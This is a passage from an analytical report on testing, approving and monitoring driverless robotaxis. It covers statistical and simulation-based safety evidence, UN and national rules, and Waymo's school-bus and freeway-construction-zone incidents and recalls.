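Waymo's record suggests that its average performance carries over fairly well from one large, warm American city to another. Its rate of injury crashes was below the human rate in all five areas compared, by amounts ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In Atlanta, which was added to the comparison in June 2026, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 55.

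There is much less evidence on serious crashes in Atlanta. Waymo recorded none there through the end of June and lists this as a 100% reduction. But average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report of an October collision in Atlanta. A speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to yield, and two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. If the police classified those injuries as serious, the reduction is no longer 100%, even though the Waymo was stationary.

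Moving to a new city matters more for emergencies than these averages suggest. Sirens, police gestures, fire brigade procedures and evacuation routes differ from place to place, so a faultless record around ambulances in Phoenix is only partial evidence that a vehicle will handle them well in London.

### Bayesian arguments

If driving alone can't supply enough evidence, a company can use Bayesian methods to combine it with other evidence, such as design analysis, track tests and experience with earlier versions. Assessors estimate how probable different failure rates are before the driving starts, then update those probabilities with the results.

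The method achieves little without good prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if assessors start out considering all failure rates equally likely, a period without failure gives them only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. After 275 million miles without a death, they could therefore be only 50% confident of no deaths in the next 275 million.

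Strong prior evidence can considerably reduce the distance required. Suppose an ADS is either good, with one serious failure per billion miles, or bad, with one per 50 million, and an authority will accept it once the probability that it is bad is 5% or less. The zero-failure bound requires 150 million failure-free miles to rule out the bad rate. Assessors who begin 50% sure that the ADS is good need 155 million, those who begin 90% sure need 39 million, and those who begin 95% sure need none.

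The method is dangerous because, as the last figure shows, the result can depend more on the assessors' starting opinion than on the vehicle, and the company usually supplies most of the material behind that opinion. An authority should ask how the required mileage changes if the assessors are less confident, and what evidence justifies the higher confidence figure. It should also insist that the choice between "good" and "bad" is realistic. The example leaves out an ADS that is good in ordinary traffic but bad in wildfires. The assessors therefore give that possibility a probability of zero, and no number of clean miles can raise it.

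Failure rates that can be measured are still worth measuring, even though others cannot be. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Emergencies also vary in how easily their failure rates can be measured. A large fleet meets ambulances often enough for its developer to estimate a useful upper limit on its failure rate within weeks, so an authority has little reason to accept a safety argument without numbers for these encounters. For situations that arise once in 100 million miles, neither fleet mileage nor a Bayesian formula can produce a trustworthy estimate unless the prior evidence is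 already very strong. Much of that evidence would have to come from simulated miles, which are useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles real driving.

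## Simulation, scenario coverage and limits on use

A simulator can produce rare events as often as a tester wants, so it is the obvious way to make up for their shortage on real roads. Developers also work through systematic lists of situations, and they limit where their vehicles drive and how many they release.

### Importance sampling

Simulating ordinary traffic would waste nearly all the computing time on uneventful driving. With importance sampling, testers make dangerous situations far more common in the simulator than in reality, then correct the result for the difference.

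Suppose that a child runs out on one in 100,000 drives along a street of parked cars, and that an ADS hits the child in 2% of these cases. The collision rate is then one in 5 million drives. A tester who simulated ordinary traffic would need about 500 million drives to see the 100 collisions needed to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

The tester could instead make a child run out on every second drive. In 10,000 simulated drives, about 5,000 would then include a child and about 100 would end in a collision. Children run out 50,000 times too often in this simulation, so each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of one:

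(100 / 50,000) / 10,000 = 1 / 5,000,000

The tester gets the same answer, with the same precision, from 1/50,000 as many drives. In general, the tester weights each collision by P/Q, where P is the probability of the situation in real traffic and Q is its probability in the simulator.

The estimate is only as accurate as P. If children really run out on one drive in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulated drives won't correct it. If nobody put a situation into the simulator, Q is zero for it and the estimate omits its collisions.

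*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that a simulated drive is dangerous under ordinary traffic conditions. A function f scores the safety of each drive X, and the drive counts as dangerous if f(X) is at or below a threshold γ. The paper takes this approach because it considers proof of "correct" driving infeasible. Its example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether running the light is correct depends on the danger to people nearby and on whether the specification forbids it. As with the ambulance at the red light, someone has to decide this before a simulator can count failures.

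### The accelerated tests of 2023

The best-known use of this idea is a 2023 *Nature* study by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues. They wanted to overcome the "curse of rarity", their name for the lack of information about rare events in ordinary driving data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes this problem.

In the 2023 study, neural networks controlled the traffic around the vehicle under test. The researchers removed the long stretches of responsible driving from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The virtual drivers learned to create such moments much more often than real drivers do. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) claims that the method can reduce the required testing miles by 99.99%. That would be a factor of 10,000, although the headline gives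 one thousand.

The researchers tried the method with real automated vehicles on an urban and a highway test track in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. The vehicles' decisions and movements were real, but a real camera cannot see a virtual car, so the setup was a much weaker test of perception. It also accelerated the testing of only one of the five kinds of emergency, the sudden traffic conflict, and does not show how a car responds to police tape, for example.

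Removing uneventful driving also requires software that can recognise a dangerous moment. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Feng co-wrote, reports that existing methods tend to be either too cautious or prone to overlooking dangerous events. A filter that looks for near-collisions would probably discard a scenario in which a robotaxi is parked across the exit of a fire station.

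### Generated driving worlds

In older simulators, engineers write the physics and either build the streets or reconstruct them from recordings. Developers have since begun using generative world models, AI models that produce what the car's sensors would record and update it as the car moves. This makes the test "closed-loop", meaning that each action changes what happens next. In an open-loop test, the ADS only responds to a fixed recording. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a generative world model, points out that open-loop scores miss errors that build up through interaction.

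Waymo (2026) introduced a world model in February, based on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. Genie had learned from a large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an escape from a fire and an elephant. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the road, or simulate what would have happened if the car had taken another route.

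This is an advance for disasters because engineers can simulate ones the fleet has never recorded. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well the simulation results predict real driving. A simulated fire can look convincing even if its smoke affects lidar pulses differently from real smoke, or if the people running from it don't move the way frightened people do.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a world model may produce video that looks perfect but is physically impossible, and that a model with good open-loop scores may drift catastrophically in closed-loop use. Developers mostly score simulated road users by how close their predicted positions come to recorded ones, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) finds mounting evidence that these scores correlate poorly with closed-loop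 quality.

Some developers now check the simulator itself. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares the same driving software in a generated world and in one reconstructed from recordings, with nothing else changed. This isolates the effect of the simulator, although two simulators can produce the same result and both be wrong about the road. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a replay of a human driver's recorded path completed all 90 simulated events. This shows that the events can be completed in the simulator, but not that a car that would fail in reality would also fail there.

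Each simulation of those 90 events starts 1.2 seconds before the event, so it cannot show whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the robotaxi does. The simulations would therefore also be useless for testing encounters with an ambulance, which would keep to its recorded path even if the robotaxi blocked it.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels that a world model must reach in order before its results count as safety evidence. The last column applies them to an ambulance.

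| Level | What the developer must show | Example with an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The world looks coherent and stable | The ambulance keeps its shape from frame to frame |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different outcomes | It gets past only if the robotaxi moves |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within declared conditions and a declared length of time, and the simulator refuses others | It brakes like a real ambulance on city streets, and the simulator rejects a request for snow |
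| L3 | One can tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving software | After a collision, engineers can tell whether the ambulance moved impossibly or the robotaxi drove badly |
| L4 | Results in the simulator predict results in reality | Vehicles that do well also do well with a real ambulance on a track |

The researchers tested two driving world models on the lower levels, and the one with the better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions. Two models are a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that world models learn mainly from recordings of people driving normally, so their predictions are least reliable when a car does something unusual, as it often must in an emergency.

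### How the UN rules judge a simulator

Under the UN rules, manufacturers may use simulation as evidence only if their tools are credible. The UN regulation on driver assistance, reproduced on EUR-Lex, already had an annex on assessing a "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator together with its models and data. That approach looks at five properties:

- capability, or what the simulator can represent
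- accuracy, or how closely its results match measurements
- correctness of the code and data
- usability, including the training that staff need
- fitness for the particular ADS and its ODD

UNECE's *Draft provisions for virtual testing credibility assessment* (2024) proposed making earlier UN guidelines on this subject binding in the ADS rules. According to Sidley, the draft GTR emphasised that users must understand a simulator's limitations, and authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

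The usual way to check a simulator's accuracy is to carry out the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a track. If a car stops in 12.0 metres on the track and 12.4 in the simulator, the difference hardly matters for a motorway merge, but it matters when the car would stop just short of a child. An authority can also choose which cases to repeat. If it picks 59 at random from those the manufacturer simulated, and the simulator is right about all of them, the authority can be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 5% of the whole set.

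That confidence doesn't extend to events outside the set. A simulator that doesn't include police tape can't show a car driving through it, however accurately it models brakes and cameras. World models make tape easier to add, but someone must think to ask for it and then check that the simulated sensors detect a thin plastic strip as poorly as real ones do. If a company trains its ADS and its simulator on the same recordings, they may have the same blind spots.

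UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) calls for a mix of virtual, track and road tests. For ambulance encounters, this mix is useful because a simulator can supply thousands of junctions, a track can supply a few dozen runs with a real siren, and public roads can supply unstaged encounters. An auditor can find out what the company did about failed runs. UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) also covers confirmatory tests, which an authority uses to check the manufacturer's claims. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission listed safety case suitability testing among the subjects needing further work.

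### From one scenario to 43,200 test cases

Simulation and track testing both require a list of situations. The EU's approval of fully automated vehicles "relies heavily" on traffic scenarios for each use case, according to a text on EUR-Lex.

Engineers usually develop a scenario in three steps, which the German research project PEGASUS made popular. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a child runs out from between parked cars". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values, such as a car speed between 10 and 45 km/h. A concrete scenario has one value for each quantity, so a tester can run it.

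The 2022 standard ISO 34502 provides a framework for this kind of testing. It groups dangers by the part of driving they disturb. Low sun disturbs perception, a car cutting in disturbs the judgement of traffic, and a slippery bend disturbs control of the vehicle. The standard applies to motorways and similar roads and excludes misuse and cybersecurity.

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. For the child, a tester might choose 8 car speeds, 5 running speeds, 10 distances at which the child appears, 3 body heights, 3 colours of clothing, 4 light conditions and 3 road surfaces:

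8 × 5 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 43,200

One computer running in real time would need five days to simulate the tests at ten seconds each. The same tests on a track, at 15 minutes each, would take more than a year of non-stop work. Adding a second child, with its own running speed, distance, height and clothing, multiplies the number of tests by 450. One computer would then need about six years, although a company can use thousands of computers at once.

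Testers can save effort with pairwise testing, which requires only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. For the single child, this takes at least 80 tests, because there are 80 pairs of car speed and distance. Pairwise testing finds many faults with few tests, but it can miss a failure that needs three particular values. For example, 80 tests can include at most a quarter of the 320 combinations of car speed, distance and light.

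### What "90% covered" can mean

If a company says it has covered 90% of scenarios, an assessor should ask what the percentage measures, because the same 80 tests cover 100% of the pairs but less than 0.2% of the 43,200 combinations.

The company may also mean 90% of the scenario types in its catalogue, a figure that depends on what the catalogue contains. Or it may have compared the catalogue with recorded traffic and found that 90% of the driving matched something in it, which is easy to achieve because most driving consists of following other cars and waiting at lights.

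The most useful figure would be the share of risk covered, which can be much lower than the share of situations covered. Suppose a catalogue includes 90% of the difficult situations a fleet meets, and the ADS fails in one in 10,000 of them. In the other 10%, which nobody has tested, it fails in one in 100. About 92% of all failures then come from situations outside the catalogue. A company can't calculate the share of risk covered without knowing how its vehicles behave in situations it hasn't tested, so coverage should never replace a failure rate.

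### Emergencies in published catalogues

Catalogues contain some kinds of emergency far more often than others, partly because of their sources. In 2007, US transport researchers published a widely used typology of 37 crash scenarios. They built it from crash records, so it cannot include an ambulance that arrives late without hitting anything. California PATH, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, instead listed 28 driving skills, including yielding to emergency vehicles and following police directions. The table compares these two lists with ISO 34502, the French DGITM method and the rules described earlier.

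| Kind of emergency | What they include | What they leave out or barely treat |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden traffic conflict | Cut-ins, hard braking, pedestrians and cyclists | Several conflicts at once |
| Failure of vehicle or support | Vehicle failures, and failure scenarios that EU applicants select | A whole fleet losing its support |
| External emergency | Emergency vehicles and police directing traffic | Police tape, evacuation from a fire |
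| Occupant emergency | Almost nothing | Illness, assault, fire in the cabin |
| Deliberate interference | Threats to computers, under Regulation 155 | A robber standing in front of the car |

Ordinary test methods could close many of the gaps. An actor can lie motionless on the back seat, and a simulator can cut off remote assistance to a whole fleet during a power cut. Testers' lists seldom include these scenarios because they are lists of traffic situations. An authority could fix this by working with ambulance crews, police and taxi drivers to write a short list of emergencies that must be tested. It would publish the list but keep the exact speeds and positions secret.

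### Whether a narrow operating domain removes the tail

A developer can avoid some dangers without testing for them. Burton and McDermid note that ISO 21448 allows developers to handle known weaknesses by restricting the operating conditions as well as by changing the design. If an ADS can't recognise black ice, the developer can keep it off the road in freezing weather.

Lower speed helps with almost every sudden conflict. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 5 metres from 20 km/h. A shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h can therefore avoid many collisions that would be inevitable at normal city speed, and those it cannot avoid are less severe.

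A narrower ODD can remove dangers tied to a place, a season or a speed. A shuttle in Phoenix will not meet a snowplough, and one that stays off motorways will not meet a lorry's spare wheel at 110 km/h. Supporters of restrictions sometimes claim that a narrow enough ODD removes the whole tail of rare events, but it does not remove ambulances, heart attacks or crime, and shrinking the area may even make encounters with them more common. If a company moves its vehicles from suburbs with one ambulance encounter every 10,000 kilometres to a smaller area in the city centre with one every 1,000, each vehicle will meet ten times as many ambulances per kilometre.

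A small area also allows the company to make preparations that it could not make for a whole country. On a five-kilometre route, engineers can map every fire station exit and level crossing, record the local sirens and rehearse an evacuation with the fire brigade.

Restrictions can also fail in practice, as when a routing error put a Waymo on US 101 in 2025. Weather can change during a trip, and stopping the car when snow begins replaces one danger with another. It is safer to withdraw the fleet when bad weather is forecast. A company could do the same on days of extreme fire danger. This would be one of the few restrictions that reduce the wildfire risk to passengers, though residents without cars would lose the service.

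Companies might also avoid districts where passengers are often attacked. This would protect some passengers, but residents would lose the service because of other people's crimes. A regulator should at least require companies to justify such exclusions openly instead of hiding them in a map of the ODD.

### Staged release

Capping the size of the first fleet limits the harm from unforeseen flaws but also affects how soon anyone finds them. Suppose a flaw causes one serious crash every 10 million kilometres, and the company needs two weeks after the first crash to find the cause and withdraw the software. Each vehicle drives 100,000 kilometres a year.

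| Fleet | Average time to the first crash | Further crashes during the two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 4 |

The small fleet does the least damage but takes the longest to reveal the flaw. Each stage should therefore end after a fixed distance rather than a fixed time. For a 95% chance of at least one such crash, a stage would have to cover 30 million kilometres, which would take 100 vehicles three years and 1,000 vehicles about 16 weeks. A company could reasonably use a short first stage to look for gross errors and a longer second stage to look for rarer flaws.

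Besides distance, the authority should list the conditions that a stage must include, because a stage that runs from January to April will include no summer wildfires.

### One learned model from camera to steering

All these methods are harder to apply to an "end-to-end" ADS, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. In a more traditional ADS, separate parts detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. If this kind of ADS fails to make way for an ambulance, engineers can check whether its siren detector worked, but an end-to-end model may not have one.

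According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group study such systems in three steps: identify the main issues, discuss them and any special requirements, and then consider amendments. One benefit Japan listed is lower cost, because such systems depend less on detailed maps. In an emergency, however, a car without a detailed map has to detect for itself that it is about to stop on a level crossing.

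Because its decisions are hard to trace, an end-to-end model may also pass a test for the wrong reason. For example, a car may move aside for ambulances only because it has learned to copy the cars around it, and would fail to do so on an empty street. Testers can look for such shortcuts without examining the model's internals by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the other cars and then the siren. This is slower than inspecting a separate detector, and it finds only the shortcuts that testers suspect.

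The best argument for an end-to-end model is that it may cope better with events nobody foresaw. Engineers who write separate categories for pedestrians, cars and cyclists have to decide which category a horse belongs in, whereas a model trained on very varied data may give it room without classifying it. No catalogue can contain every event, so that ability might matter more than being able to trace the model's decisions.

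*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that end-to-end driving software often does well in conditions like its training data but degrades sharply in others. Large pretrained models help most with perception, but decisions involving other road users can still fail when behaviour or rules change. These models also make it harder to trace a failure to its cause. Burton and McDermid left end-to-end systems out of their 2023 proposals because such systems raised too many open questions.

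The authority could require a manufacturer that relies on better generalisation to demonstrate it. The authority would choose kinds of event that the manufacturer had kept out of the training data, such as a horse or a fallen cable, and test the car on them. If the car handled 47 of 50 kinds, its true success rate on similar kinds would be between about 83% and 99%, with 95% confidence. This estimate would be rough, and a manufacturer that trains on billions of video frames might struggle to prove that none of them contained a horse. The test would still provide better evidence than a claim that the model understands the world.

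According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group put end-to-end systems on the agenda for its December 2026 meeting. A separate UN group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027. Until there are specific requirements, authorities can judge an end-to-end system only by the general ones, and they should allow it in fewer vehicles at first if its maker can't explain its behavior.

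## Monitoring, recall and suspension after approval

Tests before release cover only what someone thought to test, so every regime also relies on finding failures in service and correcting them. Robotaxis suit this approach in some ways, because the company owns the cars, records what they do and can replace their software within days. But the approach works only if someone notices a failure early and someone checks the repair.

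### From a failure on the road to a checked repair

Suppose that robotaxis sometimes drive through police tape. Someone first has to detect the failure. This can be hard because an ADS that mistakes the tape for litter may not log anything unusual. A police officer, a bystander or an engineer searching old recordings may find the failure. The company then reports it to the regulator, who can ask whether other companies' cars do the same. Engineers analyse the cause and estimate how often the failure occurs. They then change the software and, until the change is ready, keep the cars away from places where the failure happens.

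Finally, someone has to confirm that the failure has stopped. Engineers can hang tape across a test track to check whether they have removed the cause they found. They can also count how often the cars still fail at real crash scenes, which takes longer but would reveal a second cause that nobody had suspected.

### What companies must report

Once it enters into force, Regulation 185 will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report to the approval authority. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that explains which occurrences are reportable, supplies report templates and defines the thresholds for critical occurrences. Under the UN approach, manufacturers report critical occurrences individually and early, and the rest in periodic reports. The thresholds matter because the fleet's software may have changed several times by the time a periodic report arrives.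 Reportable occurrences include failures to reach an MRC.

In the United States, NHTSA has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021, under a standing order. A company must report a crash if its ADS was active within the 30 seconds before impact, even if its car contributed to the crash without touching anything. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, on the grounds that the changes had reduced the burden and focused reporting more on safety-critical information. The order covers only crashes, which is a bigger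 limitation than the longer deadline, since four extra days make little difference to most investigations.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is broader, although most of it is not yet in operation. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and publish annual reports. It can demand information from a company, order it to fix a failing, fine it, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information is a criminal offence. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate the causes of incidents and leave the courts to decide who is to blame. People inside a company may speak more freely to such an inspector than to someone preparing a prosecution.

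California collects crash reports too, but it also collects reports on immobilised vehicles and police notices of non-compliance, neither of which requires a collision.

### Emergencies that leave no crash report

In May 2026 a Waymo carrying a couple to San Francisco drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Elliot Slade, one of the passengers, thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential area. If the car hurt nobody and damaged nothing, the federal order did not require a report.

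Most emergencies outside the category of sudden traffic conflicts can escape a crash-based system in the same way:

| Event | Federal crash report? | Who might have a record |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi delays an ambulance for two minutes | No | The ambulance crew, or the company if it logs sirens |
| A robotaxi drives through police tape | No, unless it hits something | Police, bystanders |
| A passenger is frightened or trapped | No | The company's call records |
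| A passenger collapses and staff do not notice | No | The hospital |
| A fleet blocks junctions during a power cut | No | Emergency dispatchers, and California if the cars need retrieving |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | No | Cameras on the bus |

In most of these cases, the regulator learns of the problem only if the company reports it voluntarily or an outsider complains. A passenger distressed enough to scream at the vehicle's screen may complain, but a patient who waited two extra minutes for help probably won't, because they will probably never learn what caused the delay.

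### Leading and lagging indicators

Injuries and deaths are lagging indicators, since they are harm that has already occurred. Leading indicators, such as near misses, hard braking and failures to yield, tend to come before harm. They are more frequent, so they can reveal a problem sooner. But they are useful only if they rise and fall with the harm. Hard braking may not, because it can mean either that a car noticed a hazard late or that it saved someone's life.

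The European Commission tested two such indicators in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it used SHRP2, a collection of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The Commission scored each indicator by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

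These scores are good, but they provide little evidence about driverless fleets. SHRP2 recorded American volunteers driving their own cars, and a robotaxi that brakes faster than a person may be safe at a following distance that would be dangerous for a human. Recognising a crash is also easier than predicting one. The gap to the car ahead shrinks before almost any rear-end collision, so a short gap during a crash doesn't show that a fleet with shorter gaps will have more crashes next year.

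Even an accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms when crashes are rare. A score of 0.883 roughly corresponds to detecting 80% of crashes while wrongly flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, the indicator would flag about 20,000 of every 100,000 stretches, with an 80% chance that the crash was among them. Analysts could still use it to see whether a fleet had become riskier after an update.

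Neither indicator would detect a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance. Companies would need to count failed yields to detect this, and the Commission's test provides no evidence on how well such a count predicts harm. That matters less for ambulances and school buses, because failing to yield to them is itself a failure, whether or not it predicts harm.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for school buses and then driving on past children while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, a feature that should help ambulances but also applied to buses. A software release dated 20 August changed a different part of the ADS, which predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the ADS began to classify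 itself as being in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that engineers later identified as the first. On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta drove round the front of a bus and past children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report of the Atlanta incident prompted the federal investigation, although no crash or injury was on file. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the Austin school district's buses filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November.

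The district's lawyers set out their demands in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The first known event was on 22 September 2025, and the rest followed at these intervals:

| Date | Event | Days since first known event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 | NHTSA |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix | 38 | NHTSA |
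| 5 November | Rollout begins, and Waymo tells the district that updates are in place | 44 | NHTSA, Austin ISD |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 | NHTSA |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop service in school travel hours | 59 | Austin ISD |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 79 | NHTSA |

A conventional recall can take years to reach most cars because owners have to bring them to a workshop. Waymo finished updating its whole fleet 18 days after deciding to do so and 23 days before filing the recall. For a robotaxi company, a recall can therefore be mainly a public record of a defect, which is still useful because it gives a date and a diagnosis that others can check. Outside pressure may have contributed to Waymo's recall. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School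 Bus Follow Up Austin*), and Waymo's safety board decided on one eight days later.

Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week that autumn, so it covered about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the rollout. The company recorded no collisions from the defect in that time.

### Violations after the fix

Five of the 19 violations in Austin occurred after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. They show that the letter was premature, but not that the fix failed, because Waymo was still rolling it out. The violation on 1 December is stronger evidence of failure because every car had the fix by then. A district official said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

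Waymo's diagnosis also left at least seven of the district's 19 cases unexplained, because it linked only 12 citations to the defect.

Another cause appeared on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which may have made the wrong answer seem plausible. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA. The corrected software could have performed perfectly in track tests without revealing this problem, because the agent made the error.

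On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had found occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

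Neither statement gives a failure rate. Most incidents could have happened after the fix even if it greatly reduced their frequency, because the cars drove for much longer after the fix than between the faulty release and the fix. The number of citations also depends on whether a camera films the car, whether the authorities act on the footage, and whether schools are closed for the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA referred only to "a large number" of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

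The company needed eight weeks to detect, analyse and correct one cause. The public check of that correction began almost a year after the rollout ended and had reached no conclusion by late November 2026. Such delays are not unusual. An earlier NHTSA investigation of Waymo took 14 months, during which the company issued two recalls, according to *NHTSA closes Waymo investigation key takeaways for the AV industry* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

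A regulator could check safety fixes much faster by requiring a count of encounters after each one. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 500 stopped school buses each school day, or 3,000 in six school days. If the cars stopped properly for all 3,000, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that they fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. If they failed to stop properly for ten, the regulator would know within two weeks that the problem remained. Someone outside the company, such as a school district with cameras, should also check a sample of the count.

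### Restricting part of a service

A regulator that waits for proof of a defect may leave the public at risk for months, but suspending a whole fleet can seem excessive when its vehicles fail in only one situation. California's action on freeways in November 2026 is an example of a narrower sanction.

Waymo paused its freeway service in May because its cars kept entering construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the service later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break. On 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped its freeway service in other states too.

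The department acted within six days of the Burlingame incident, without waiting for a finding on the cause. The ban applies until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its robotaxis may still operate on ordinary streets, whereas in 2023 the state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. The ban therefore stopped the kind of driving that had gone wrong and left most of the service in place. But it came half a year after the first pause, and only after an earlier restriction and a repair had failed. Officials could have required evidence from construction zones before the service resumed.

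An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The average again did not reflect the problem, because none of the November incursions caused a collision.

Recalls can also begin before a permanent repair exists. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. It had only an interim remedy at the time, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer directing traffic but collided after something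 temporarily blocked the officer from view.

### The dispute over learning on public roads

Waymo refused the Austin school district's demand to stop driving during school travel hours, and Philip Koopman accused the company of choosing to gamble with children's lives (Génération-NT's *Les robotaxis Waymo continuent d'ignorer les bus scolaires malgré les correctifs*). His remark reflects a general objection to finding failures in service, that the public bears the risk while the company gains most of the commercial benefit from what it learns. Unlike a passenger, a child crossing in front of a school bus hasn't chosen to be involved.

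The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths if the vehicles are safer than human drivers on average. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled this choice in 2017 and found that, in nearly all the scenarios they considered, releasing vehicles only slightly safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Human drivers also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*), and Waymo believed that its updated cars did better than humans around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

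A rough calculation for Austin shows the trade-off. Waymo's crash comparison implies that its cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than average human drivers would have had. Suppose the pause had shifted 100,000 miles a week from robotaxis to average human drivers. It would then have caused one extra serious crash about every 49 weeks and, at the district's rate of 1.5 violations a week, prevented about 74 violations in that time. Counting total harm alone, the pause would have been worthwhile only if more than one in 74 of those violations would have seriously injured a child. That seems unlikely, since the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians.

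The reply is therefore strong against a long general pause, but weaker when a company can avoid the danger while giving up less driving. Waymo could have asked the district for its bus timetable and routed cars away from the stops for a few minutes at a time, which would hardly have reduced its mileage. It could also have staged a stopped bus on a track before each release, since school buses are common and easy to borrow. Doing better than the average driver also does not excuse passing a bus illegally, which a competent and careful driver wouldn't do.

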